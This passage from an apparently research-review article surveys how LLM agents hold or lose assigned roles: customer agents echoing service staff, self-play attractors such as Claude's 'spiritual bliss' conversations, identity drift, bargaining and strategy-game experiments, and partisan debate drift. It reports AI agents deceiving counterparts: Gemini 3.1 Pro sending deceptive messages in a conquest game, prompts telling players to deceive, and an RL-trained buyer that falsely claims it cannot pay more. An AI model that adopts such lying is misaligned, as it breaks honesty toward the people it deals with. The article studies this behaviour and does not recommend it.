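- A seller that reverts to the assistant default still sounds like a seller. It might be offering discounts that it should refuse, but the judge was looking for hotel staff who talk like guests.

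The last of these matters most for assigned opponents, because an agent told to be a hard seller could stop bargaining hard altogether without raising the echoing rate.

Both causes probably operate, with training making the model likely to slip out of the customer role and the partner's messages giving it wording to copy. To separate them, researchers could have the same model play each role in turn, or have two models play consumers, such as two people haggling over a used sofa, so that neither has a service agent's language to copy. A model that still began offering assistance would be reverting to its trained habit.

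### Anti-echoing prompts and stated roles

Shekkizhar and colleagues wrote three versions of each agent's identity. The shortest gave little more than the role. A longer one told the customer agent to act as someone who needs a room and is comparing offers. The most explicit added that the agent represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue or occupancy.

The explicit wording reduced echoing a little in some models but hardly at all in the worst one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose echoing rate stayed between 64% and 73% under all three versions of the prompt. The shortest version, "You are a customer agent", is ambiguous because companies use much the same phrase for their support staff. But Gemini 2.5 Flash kept echoing under the explicit version, which removes the ambiguity, so ambiguous wording cannot be the main cause for that model.

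Changing the reply format worked much better. On every turn, the researchers had each agent fill in two fields, a short description of its own role and then its message, and passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to 9% across the GPT and Claude Sonnet models they tested. The model writes its role immediately before its message, so the reminder is always the most recent text.

The result leaves out Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which had the largest problem, because they did not support tools and structured replies together. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were already at about this level without the new format, so most of the improvement must have come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

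Another attempt made things worse. Every few turns, the software added a line to the end of the agent's own last message in the transcript, restating its identity under a heading about "internal reassertion". The agents began to write this line into their real messages, where the partner could see it. One agent playing a customer told the hotel that its reservation was confirmed, asked if there was anything else it could help with, and ended by declaring itself a customer agent. A model continues the text it has, and in this transcript its messages ended with a declaration of identity, whatever came before.

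### End states in self-play debates

An echoing agent becomes more like a partner that has a different job. When both agents are copies of one model, a conversation can also settle into a pattern that neither prompt mentions. Ko and Geiping looked for these patterns in debates on 20 controversial topics, including zoos, the death penalty and free college. They used ten models, from small ones such as GPT-4.1 nano to Claude Opus 4.5, though not every analysis covers all ten. Debates ran for 20 turns, except those between two copies of Opus 4.5, which ran for 10 because of the cost.

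Ko and Geiping converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the average for its topic, and followed each debate through the resulting space. All the debates began in about the same region and then separated, with each model moving toward its own region. They call these regions attractors, a term from dynamical systems theory for a state that a system settles into from many starting points.

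An LLM judge scored the replies from 0 to 1 on traits such as agreement and rebuttal, which gives some idea of what the regions contain. Claude Haiku 4.5 talked about the conversation itself the most, scoring 0.331 on this trait, while the next highest model scored 0.116. Grok 4.1 kept arguing, with the highest score for rebuttal (0.186) and the lowest for agreement (0.123). Nemotron 3 Nano, a small Nvidia model, scored 0.837 for agreement and 0.028 for rebuttal. Ko and Geiping had given the two copies opposite views on every topic, but the Nemotron agents mostly agreed with each other, and did so forcefully.

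Ko and Geiping reran the debates with both agents as neutral "discussants" to test whether the opposed roles produced these patterns. The models still separated into their own regions, so the roles had not created the end states. It is less clear whether the roles changed them, because the comparison relies on plots and the main statistics average the supporter and the opposer together. The roles were also mild. Ko and Geiping told each agent that it believed a certain viewpoint and asked for thoughtful contributions, but never told it to win.

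The statistic they use to show that the regions are distinct is weaker than it appears. For model $A$ it is

$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

where $W(A)$ is the average squared distance of $A$'s final replies from their own centre, and $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between a final reply by $A$ and one by $B$. They read any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the numerator always breaks down into

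$$d^2(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two centres. The score can therefore never fall below 1, and two models with identical regions would score 2. The published scores run from 1.50 to 4.08. For Grok, the squared distance between its centre and that of its nearest rival works out at about 0.10, while its own spread is 0.31.

Better evidence comes from repeated runs, which ended in similar places, and from three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5) whose centres are far apart compared with each model's own spread. In these three, the final replies on different topics were closer together than the first ones, while in the other five models in that analysis, including both Claude models, they were further apart. The term "attractor" therefore describes only some of the models well and applies loosely to the rest.

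### Different models pulling on each other

Ko and Geiping also paired different models. Unlike self-play, this can separate copying the partner from a model's own habits. Across 17 pairs, the distance between the two sides' final replies was on average 23.6% smaller than when each model debated itself. The reduction was 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano and about zero for Grok with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

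They also measured how far each model moved, on a scale where 0 means it finished where it does in self-play and 1 means it finished where its partner does in self-play. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, at 0.665, and Claude Haiku least, at 0.266. These levels are probably too high. If a model's self-play debate on a topic happened to end in an unusual place, its next debate would tend to end somewhere more typical, and the measure can count that as movement towards the partner. The differences between models are more reliable, and Haiku moved less than every partner it met.

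Models picked up some of their partners' manner. Haiku's partners began to comment on the conversation, and the partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. The researchers also had the agents rate statements about the topic from 1 to 5 after each turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents on both sides tended to drift towards neutral, and GPT agents with the opposing role sometimes grew more supportive of the proposal. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout, but it also leaned towards support when it had no side to defend, so its steadiness is poor evidence that it was keeping to a role.

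### Claude in conversation with itself

The best-known end state of this kind comes from Claude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests published in May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were told little more than to do as they liked. In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most of the conversations had turned to cosmic unity, Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 transcripts, about 96 times each on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

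Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it did not train the model to behave this way. Ko and Geiping mention one possible explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth and the increases compound. The conversations were also artificially long. When Anthropic let the copies stop at any point, they did so after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and exchanged thanks but not reached the spiritual part.

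The same thing happened less often when the model had a specific task or role. In Anthropic's automated safety tests, which assigned such tasks and roles, some of them harmful, about 13% of interactions reached the state within 50 turns. In the published example, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour from Opus 4. The model began with a criminal plan involving darknet nodes and laundered cryptocurrency. Halfway through, it was explaining that the system had only ever wanted people to outgrow it, and it ended with lines in the style of a Zen text.

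When a model playing a villain drifts into spiritual bliss, the result is neither hostile nor useful to anybody, which complicates the idea of reversion. If the default is whatever a model does with no role, then spiritual bliss was the default for two Opus 4 copies left alone together, and a model playing a criminal that ends up there has reverted to its default without becoming a helpful assistant. A matched baseline for self-play therefore has to be another self-play conversation without the roles.

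The 13% is hard to interpret beyond that. It combines ordinary tasks with harmful roles, and in the published example the partner is an auditor, not a second copy in an opposing role. The remaining 87% also don't show that the model kept its role for 50 turns, because it could have dropped the role in some other way.

Newer Claude models settle into different patterns. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), gives the most common topic for several models across 200 conversations of 30 turns each. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). Opus 4.6 most often discussed "performativity" (about 46%), and Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (about 50%). The Opus 4 figure is much lower than the 2025 card might suggest, probably because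 it counts only the main topic of each conversation and not every mention.

According to *Section 7* of the same notes, Mythos Preview's usual topic was uncertainty, in 50% of conversations, and 55% ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself. *Overview* describes these as loops about being unable to conclude. By the spring of 2026, then, the blissful endings had given way to drier ones, but long conversations between copies still converged. The Haiku result also matches what Ko and Geiping found in debates with assigned sides, which suggests that this habit persists when the task changes.

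### Larger models and personal questions

When models answer a fixed script, the larger ones in a family keep an assigned character better. But Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) found in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* that larger models drifted more in live conversation. They had pairs of agents answer 36 questions, such as what one would most regret not having told someone, from a psychology experiment on how strangers become close. The main runs used nine models with no assigned role and 20 conversations per model.

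After 12, 24 and 36 questions, the researchers gave each agent a battery of psychological questionnaires covering personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. They counted a scale as stable if its score showed no statistically significant change. Adding up their results for all 40 scales gives these totals:

| Model family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23 (8B) | 6 (70B) | 7 (405B) |
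| Mixtral | 27 (8x7B) | 19 (8x22B) | |
| Qwen 2 | 20 (7B) | 16 (72B) | |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had 7 stable scales and GPT-4o had 5, but OpenAI has not published their sizes. In every family, the medium models were clearly less stable than the small ones. However, the largest Llama was no less stable than the one a sixth of its size.

The transcripts suggest why. The small models often declined to answer as a person and explained the topic as an AI. The larger ones played along, inventing childhoods, regrets and feelings about each other, and later treated these inventions as facts. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the small models were stable partly because they never really joined the conversation.

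The studies differ in what a model had to do to keep its score, which largely reconciles their results. In the fixed-script study, it had to stay in character as Lestat or HAL. Here, a model with no role had to continue being an AI. If larger models make better use of whatever the text contains, they will hold on to a character description longer and also take up an invented life story more readily. The same ability would then make them more stable in the fixed-script study and more likely to change in this one.

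The other difference is that a scripted interviewer never invents anything in response, while in self-play one copy's made-up regret gives the other a reason to make up its own. Both copies then have to continue from what they invented. The questions were also personal, and personal questions are among those that draw models away from the assistant persona even when the partner tells no stories of its own.

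Choi and colleagues then assigned roles to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, the models they judged to drift most. This partly tests whether size helps a model hold on to a description it has. If it does, a role should have made these two steadier. Llama's stable scales rose from 7 to 10 with emotionally sensitive personas and to 16 with outgoing, goal-oriented ones. GPT-4o's went from 5 to 6 with the first type and to 2 with the second. The researchers ran only 10 conversations for each type of persona, so a change had to be larger to count as significant, which may explain part of Llama's gain. They also deliberately paired similar personas, so none of these agents had an opponent.

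Neither result on model size applies straightforwardly to adversarial roles. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B differed greatly in Choi and colleagues' test but echoed at almost the same rate when they had a room or a car to buy. This suggests that models have much less freedom to invent when the task is concrete and involves a price. It doesn't show whether the larger model would get a better price.

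## Competitive roles in bargaining and strategy games

Echoing rates are weak evidence of whether an agent kept working for its own side. Bargaining experiments test this more directly because each agent has a private limit and makes explicit offers, so researchers can calculate what each side gained, however politely it spoke. As with hostile characters, an agent may do poorly because it bargained weakly from the start rather than because it drifted, and researchers can use the offers in each round to tell which happened.

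### Separating a soft opening from later concessions

Suppose a seller loses money below a cost $s$ and a buyer loses out above a budget $b$. If $b$ is higher than $s$, any price between them leaves both better off, and $b - s$ is the surplus they divide. A buyer who pays $p$ captures $(b-p)/(b-s)$ of the surplus, and the seller gets the rest. The seller's part divides at the buyer's first offer, $p_1$:

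$$\frac{p-s}{b-s} = \frac{p_1-s}{b-s} + \frac{p-p_1}{b-s}$$

The fraction with $p_1 - s$ is what the buyer gave away with its opening offer, and the fraction with $p - p_1$ is what it conceded afterwards.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes two negotiations over the same bottle of cologne. The list price was $70, the buyer's budget was $56, and the seller's cost, which the buyer could not see, was $23.24. In one negotiation, the buyer was Qwen3-30B, an open Alibaba model. It opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it offered $56, said this was its maximum, and paid it. The buyer captured none of the $32.76 surplus between the seller's cost and its own budget. Its opening offer gave up about 82% of that surplus, and a single concession gave up the rest.

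The other buyer was the same model after training in bargaining. It opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and bought the cologne at that price, which still gave it 79% of the surplus.

A concession therefore does not mean that an agent has left its role, since hard bargainers concede too. The pace of the concessions is more informative. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, measure a buyer's concession rate as the share of its remaining room that it gives up in one move:

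$$c_t = \frac{p_{t+1}-p_t}{b-p_t}$$

The trained buyer gave up 33% of its bargaining room and then 16%, so its position was hardening as it approached its final offer. The untrained buyer gave up 100% at once. An agent drifting towards helpfulness would give up a larger share each round while the other side offered no more in return than before.

A matched baseline is harder to build for bargaining than for a role like a sarcastic consultant, because a model with no role has no price to defend. The closest substitute is a model playing the same buyer or seller without the instruction to be hostile.

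### Buyers that open near their budget

Liu and colleagues had each of 16 buyers negotiate for 128 products from Amazon, four times per product, with at most six rounds per negotiation. Qwen3-30B played the seller, and the software blocked any sale below cost. They prompted the buyer to reach a deal at the lowest possible price in a limited number of turns, and to spend as little as possible rather than just stay within the budget.

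The untrained Qwen3-30B buyer reached a deal in 73% of negotiations and captured 24% of the surplus in those deals. It offered more than its budget in about 10% of negotiations. Larger models closed more deals but still captured less than half of the surplus. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode closed 92% and captured 33% of the surplus, Kimi K2 Thinking closed 91% and captured 37%, and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort closed 92% and captured 44%. Liu and colleagues conclude that existing models often put agreement ahead of surplus when they act as buyers.

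The untrained Qwen buyer was weak from its first offer, which on average was very close to its budget and left almost nothing to lose in later rounds. Liu and colleagues also report that models often give in within the first few turns, which would be a concession after the opening offer, but they publish no average offer for each round. The cologne transcripts are the paper's only complete record of a negotiation, so for the other buyers it is unknown how much was lost in the opening offer and how much in later concessions.

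### Concessions after the opening

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament among five models from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Every model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in total. A profitable deal was possible for 400 of the products, and for the other 200 the buyer's limit was below the seller's.

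The agents made binding offers through software commands and sent ordinary messages separately, so it was clear which prices were real offers. A negotiation could last up to ten rounds. The prompt described the agent as a skilled bargainer, forbade deals at a loss, and suggested tactics such as an aggressive opening and steadily smaller concessions. The table shows the cases in which a profitable deal was possible.

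| Model | Surplus captured as buyer | Surplus captured as seller | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 97% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86% | 95% |

Sellers did better almost everywhere, partly because the seller always named the first price. Comparing buyers is more useful for separating soft openings from fast concessions. The buyers opened similarly, with first counteroffers 34% to 40% below the seller's asking price, but their concession rates differed much more. On average, Flash gave up 67% of its remaining room per round, and o3 gave up 47%. At those rates, Flash would have 11% of its room left after two moves, and o3 would have 28%.

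Flash's poor result as a buyer thus came mainly from what it did after its opening offer. DeepSeek-V3 made the softest opening offers of the five and still captured more than Flash did. Flash gave ground quickly but closed the fewest deals of any buyer. It also ended its negotiations soonest, after 5.7 rounds on average, which suggests that it reached its limit early and walked away.

These published rates aren't yet evidence of drift, because they are averages over whole negotiations. A buyer that gave up two thirds of its bargaining room in every round could have the same average as one that began firmly and collapsed near the end. Bergemann and colleagues describe Flash's concessions as quick and uniform, which would point to a fixed habit, but they don't report concessions by round.

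The seller results show why the average can mislead. As a seller, o3 had the highest concession rate of the five models, at 55%, but also captured the most surplus, at 77%. It could concede that much and still lead because it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. A steady 55% rate would leave a seller with only 4% of its opening margin after four moves, which is hard to reconcile with o3's share of the surplus, so its price moves must have been few or very uneven.

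When o3 played both sides, the seller took 67.7% of the surplus, compared with 51.5% when DeepSeek-V3 did the same. Copies of the same model therefore do not always settle on an even split. DeepSeek-V3's near-even split may reflect a tendency to compromise, or only its modest opening asking prices.

### The one curve by turn

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) report concessions turn by turn. They gave an agent one personality trait, at a high or low level, and had it play a buyer demanding a refund. The seller had no assigned personality and wanted the buyer to withdraw a negative review. They told the buyer with low agreeableness to be critical, argumentative, harsh, cold, suspicious and hostile, and the one with high agreeableness to be kind, cooperative, compassionate, warm, trusting and empathetic.

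Han and colleagues define a concession as the distance between the buyer's current demand and a full refund:

$$\text{concession} = 100\% - \text{refund demanded}$$

The buyers started by demanding 100%, so they could differ only in later turns. The agreeable buyers' concessions grew gradually to more than 40% by the final turns, while the hostile buyers' stayed below 10% for most of the dialogue. Buyers told to be very open or very extraverted ended with concessions of around 20% to 25%.

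The agreeable buyers stayed in role when they compromised, as a kind, cooperative person would be expected to. The hostile buyers' firmness is the clearest evidence that a model can keep pursuing an adversarial aim over successive turns. There was no buyer without a personality to compare them with, but the results for buyers with other traits suggest that a typical buyer would have given up more, so the hostile buyers' firmness probably came from the instruction.

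The experiment seems to have been small, since every agreement rate in the paper is a multiple of 10%, which fits ten dialogues per condition. The paper does not name the model. Hostile buyers reached agreement in none of their disputes, and agreeable buyers in 20%. In a separate task, where two agents had to agree on which artworks to save from a fire, hostile agents reached agreement in 70% of cases and agreeable ones in 90%. The same hostile prompt therefore led to agreement far more often when both sides wanted a shared result.

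### Sellers told never to budge

Liu and colleagues provide a second test of persistence, although they designed it to test their buyers. They added a short paragraph to the seller's prompt telling it to beg desperately, insult and threaten the buyer, or stubbornly refuse almost every offer. The seller was always Qwen3-30B, so the version without the paragraph is close to a matched baseline. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

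| Seller's manner | Untrained Qwen3-30B buyer | DeepSeek-V3.1 buyer (reasoning) | Kimi K2 Thinking buyer | Trained Qwen3-30B buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added manner | 73% | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Begging | 59% | 83% | 83% | 77% |
| Insulting | 35% | 58% | 63% | 73% |
| Unyielding | 1% | 4% | 8% | 40% |

The untrained buyer and the unyielding seller were the same model with different prompts. They made a deal in about 4 of 512 negotiations. In 37% of the negotiations, the buyer offered more than its budget while the seller kept refusing. A few lines of instruction were enough to keep the seller from giving in to a copy of itself, at least for six rounds.

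A seller can easily stay in role by refusing every offer, but a seller that makes no sales is not bargaining well. The trained buyer got a deal from this seller 40% of the time, so the seller did not always stay in role against a more skilled buyer. The results don't show in which round it gave in.

The paragraph instructing the insulting seller asked for threats, rudeness and harsh language but did not mention the price. Buyers still did much worse against it. DeepSeek's average reward, which counts a failed negotiation as zero, fell from 0.32 to 0.07, and the trained buyer's fell from 0.77 to 0.50. An instruction about tone can therefore change how hard a model bargains. Liu and colleagues give two different rewards for the GPT-5.4 buyer against this seller, 0.126 and 0.227, so that result is uncertain.

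### Aggressive players in a game of conquest

In price bargaining, the two sides want opposite things, but in the game built for *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), rivals also need each other. Four players fight over a *Risk*-style map of 12 territories. Each has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players see only the territories they own or border. Once per turn, a player may open a private negotiation of up to eight messages. Players may promise a truce or send troops to help a rival, but promises aren't binding.

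The researchers recruited 40 people to play 82 games, with one person facing three AI opponents in each game. They then ran games from the same starting positions with only AI players, drawn from six models that included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. Humans won 41.5% of their games, and the AI players that replaced them won 22.0% on average.

| Behaviour in negotiations | Humans | Average AI player | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
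|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops to a rival, per deal | 0.063 | 0.382 | 0.519 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

The paper's introduction gives the human deal rate as 73.5%, but both human figures are below the AI players'. The AI players seem more accommodating on every measure, although the differences between the humans and the average AI player in immediate acceptance and kept agreements are not statistically significant. This may not explain the AI players' losses, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accommodating and won 44.6% of its games, about as many as the humans. Judging by its private reasoning, it also sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations. When promises are not binding, a player can agree readily and still pursue its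 own aim.

Changing the prompts provides stronger evidence than these comparisons. O'Neill and colleagues gave the average AI players added instructions and ran them from 162 starting positions. Telling the players to propose deals that favoured themselves raised their win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%, and telling them to seek more help from opponents had the same effect. Telling them to deceive when necessary raised the rate to 32.7%. Without any negotiation, they won 12.3% of games.

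With the aggressive prompt, players won about 14 more games out of 162. That is slightly under two standard errors if the two sets of games are treated as independent samples, so some of the difference may be luck, though the shared starting positions allow a more sensitive comparison. The result suggests that a competitive instruction can affect how a long game ends as well as the tone of its messages. The negotiation measures cover whole games, so they can't show whether players accepted too readily from the first turn or became easier to persuade over time. The aggressive players could also have softened towards the end and still won more often.

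### A buyer that learned to open low

Liu and colleagues trained their buyer with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many negotiations and training strengthens whatever earns a higher reward. The reward was the share of the surplus that the buyer captured:

$$R = \frac{b - p}{|b - s|}$$

The reward was 0 if there was no deal and negative if the buyer paid above its budget. An offer above the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model.

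The buyer's behaviour changed in four stages over 60 rounds of updates to its weights:

1. Up to about the 12th update, it learned to open with much lower offers, and its share of the surplus rose.
2. From the 12th to the 20th, the offers were so low that sellers kept refusing. Conversations grew longer and the deal rate reached its lowest point.
3. From the 20th to the 30th, it opened a little higher and deals recovered.
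4. After that, its openings fell again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. Liu and colleagues attribute this to better persuasion over several turns.

These curves track the model over the course of training, not over the rounds of a single negotiation. By the end of training, the buyer captured 84% of the surplus in its deals and almost never exceeded its budget. Its average reward was 0.41 against a GPT-5.4 seller it had not faced before. A GPT-5.4 buyer averaged 0.18 against the same seller, although it closed deals more often (91% versus 75%).

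In the cologne transcript, part of the trained buyer's persuasion was telling the seller at $30 that it could go no higher, although its budget was $56. The untrained buyer had announced its true limit. Being honest about its instructions puts an assistant at a serious disadvantage in this game, and a reward based only on price gives a model an incentive to stop being honest.

### Training that cancelled itself out

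Bergemann and colleagues first trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had conducted with itself. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. They tested them against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training.

| Result | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
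|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's surplus against GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's surplus against o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deals with GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller's deals with o3-mini when no profitable price existed | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

After imitation training, the models held out for better terms but failed to close many deals. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes, and on most measures the final models were within two percentage points of where they had started.

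Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gave a model up to 1.5 points for well-formed commands and consistent offers and up to 1 point for its share of the surplus. A deal at a loss earned no surplus points, the same as walking away, and other deals could earn some, so training on this reward encouraged closing deals. The shares and deal rates do not show whether imitation had worked by improving the opening offers, by slowing the concessions, or both.

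### Sellers that name their terms first

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers. Each negotiation covered seven to ten terms, such as price, delivery and service plans, and lasted up to 12 rounds. The seller and buyer put different private weights on the terms, so a good trade could help both. The seller scored between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on how good it was, and −0.3 for no deal.

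The sellers trained against two GPT models and then negotiated with two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each version of a seller went through the same 1,152 negotiations. The researchers trained every model size at one learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, and again at triple that rate.

| Seller's size | Untrained score | Gain at the basic rate | Gain at triple the rate | Openings that named any terms (untrained → triple rate) |
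|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | +0.001 | +0.037 | 0.4% → 0.1% |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | +0.023 | +0.089 | 4.4% → 20.7% |
| 12B | 0.525 | +0.063 | +0.076 | 2.4% → 76.6% |
| 31B | 0.542 | +0.078 | +0.080 | 26.0% → 99.7% |

The untrained sellers usually opened with conversation and no terms, as their prompt encouraged, so the buyer could set the first figures. The larger trained sellers stated most of their terms immediately. If buyers had accepted those openings, the 12B and 31B sellers would have scored 0.741 and 0.757. Their actual deals were worth 0.128 and 0.135 less, about a sixth of the opening's value. This drop is the study's closest measure of later softening. It can't be measured the same way for the untrained sellers, which seldom had an opening position to retreat from, and the study doesn't report concessions by round.

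A better opening doesn't explain all the gain. The 4.5B seller improved the most, but it named terms at the start in only a fifth of its negotiations. At the basic learning rate, the 12B and 31B sellers mostly took value from the buyer, who lost about 90% of what the seller gained. At triple that rate, the buyer lost only about half of what the seller gained, so these sellers were also finding trades that helped both sides.

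In two of the trained sellers, tone and aim were only loosely connected. Another 2.3B seller, trained at ten times the basic rate, began 53.4% of its turns with "I appreciate". It stayed courteous throughout, but in the negotiations that failed, it repeated the same refusal to concede for all 12 of its turns. This approach worked against GPT-5.6 Terra, which came from the same family as its training opponents, but not against Claude Sonnet 5.

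The 31B seller, trained at triple the rate, had the opposite problem. When selling used cars, which were not part of its training, it opened in the buyer's voice in 78.1% of negotiations. The seller always spoke first, so it had no partner to copy, although the error resembles the echoing between customers and sellers. It scored 0.644 on the cars, against 0.638 for the untrained model, so the confusion did not measurably worsen its deals.

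### Agreeableness as an explanation

The usual explanation for weak bargaining is that post-training makes models agreeable. The disclosure of the budget in the cologne negotiation fits this explanation well. So does the result that hostile instructions produce firmer bargaining, since they may counteract that agreeableness.

Liu and colleagues go further and attribute models' failures against a begging seller to "artificial empathy", but their results support this only weakly. Begging lowered the GPT-5.4 buyer's reward from 0.40 to 0.38, DeepSeek's from 0.32 to 0.28 and Kimi's from 0.34 to 0.29. The trained buyer's reward also fell, from 0.77 to 0.70, although it was supposed to be immune. Insults lowered these buyers' rewards far more than pleading did, which is the opposite of what would be expected if sympathy made them pay more.

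Gemini 2.5 Flash's results are also hard to explain by general agreeableness, which should have hurt it as both buyer and seller. It was the weakest buyer in the tournament, but it did about as well as GPT-4.1 as a seller. The seller's advantage of naming the first price may have hidden some of the weakness, though DeepSeek-V3 had the same advantage and did worse.

None of these studies compares a model before and after the preference training thought to cause agreeableness, as the comparison of OLMo versions did for villains. The Qwen buyer that Liu and colleagues call untrained had already been post-trained as a chat model. Its generosity could therefore come from that training or from bargaining examples in its pretraining text.

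### Weak numerical planning

Some failures look like mistakes with numbers. In the cologne negotiation, the untrained buyer treated $60 as within its $56 budget in its private reasoning. Weaker models in the tournament also got worse results on cheap goods, where there is less room for error. As a buyer, Flash captured 17% of the surplus when its budget was in the lowest fifth and 30% when in the highest, while o3 captured between 44% and 50% at every budget level.

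More reasoning helped models stay within their limits and complete deals, but it barely improved the prices they got. GPT-5.4 captured 44% of the surplus at high reasoning effort and 43% with reasoning off, while DeepSeek-V3.1 captured 33% either way. Reasoning raised their deal rates by six to seven percentage points. An older version of Qwen3-30B went over its budget in 25% of negotiations without reasoning and in 6% with it. The small effect on prices suggests that poor calculation is not the main reason models settle for weak ones.

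The tournament's agents also obeyed explicit limits well, holding to a minimum price much more reliably than they protected their margin above it. When a profitable deal was possible, each model broke its own limit in fewer than 1% of cases. The prompt required them to calculate a deal's value before accepting it, which probably helped. When no profitable deal existed, some models still gave in to pressure. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 agreed to sell below cost in 11.5% of these cases and Flash in 9.5%, while a copy of o3 never did.

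Planning may matter more when there are several terms to trade. According to Tabacof and Joglekar, earlier work found that models accurately understand the other side's preferences but fail to use that knowledge to make favourable exchanges. A hostile persona would be unlikely to fix this failure of strategy.

### Instructions that favour a deal

Many of these agents were required or encouraged to reach agreement. Liu and colleagues' buyer had to reach a deal in limited turns. The sellers in the Gemma study were told that any deal above their minimum was better than none, and from turn 16 of 24 both sides were told to converge. The untrained 12B and 31B sellers reached a deal in every negotiation. The instruction to converge can explain only some of these deals, because between 3.7% and 20% of the untrained sellers' deals closed at turn 16 or later.

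A model that makes concessions under such a prompt may be playing its role as written. The same caution applies to the hotel that earned ten points for every booking, and to a simulated shopkeeper who offers discounts, since a shop needs customers as well as margins.

The effect of the reward in Bergemann and colleagues' training is good evidence that incentives to close a deal can make a model bargain softly. Liu and colleagues' reward also favored closing, since it gave nothing for walking away and something for almost any deal within the budget, but their buyer became much tougher. Their reward counted only the surplus and punished losing deals, while Bergemann and colleagues gave most of the available points for other things. Liu and colleagues' training seller was also an untrained copy of the buyer, which may have been easier to push than GPT-4.1. An incentive to close therefore softens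 a bargainer mainly when nothing else makes a better price worth the risk of losing the deal.

The instructions and rewards have the most direct support of the three explanations, because the bargaining changed when researchers changed them. Adding a paragraph about stubbornness almost eliminated deals between two copies of Qwen3-30B. Agreeableness remains a plausible reason why the same model, told only to get a low price, opened so close to its limit. The buyer's prompt stated the aim clearly but did not produce a hard opening offer, whereas the seller told to refuse almost everything had a specific behaviour to follow.

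## Assigned partisans in simulated debates

When a model is told to argue as a Republican or a Democrat, researchers track whether it keeps its stance, either by asking it to rate a statement at intervals or by having a judge rate its speeches. Models answer political questions in a fairly consistent direction when they haven't been assigned a side, so an assigned partisan may have to resist both its opponent's arguments and the model's usual answers.

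### A Republican, a Democrat and a default American

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) were the first to show clearly which side gives way in these debates. They had a language model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including each one's position on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent, the default, was told only "You are an American", so that its answers would show the model's own leaning.

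Each debate had one agent of each kind, and the agents took turns speaking. Before the debate and after each round of three replies, the researchers asked every agent to rate the seriousness of the issue from 0 to 10. They kept these ratings out of the transcript, so no agent saw its own earlier scores or another agent's. They averaged the ratings over 40 debates per topic.

The default agent hardly moved, and the partisan agents moved towards it. On three of the four topics, the default agent leaned towards the Democrats, and the Republican agent gave up much of its position. On illegal immigration, where the default agent took neither side, the partisan agents tended to converge on a middle position. These results are for GPT-3.5, but two small open models, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, behaved similarly.

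Most of the change came in the first cycle, after each agent had spoken once, and little came after the third. One cycle adds too little text to dilute the role prompt much, so the timing fits a pull from training better than fading attention to the prompt.

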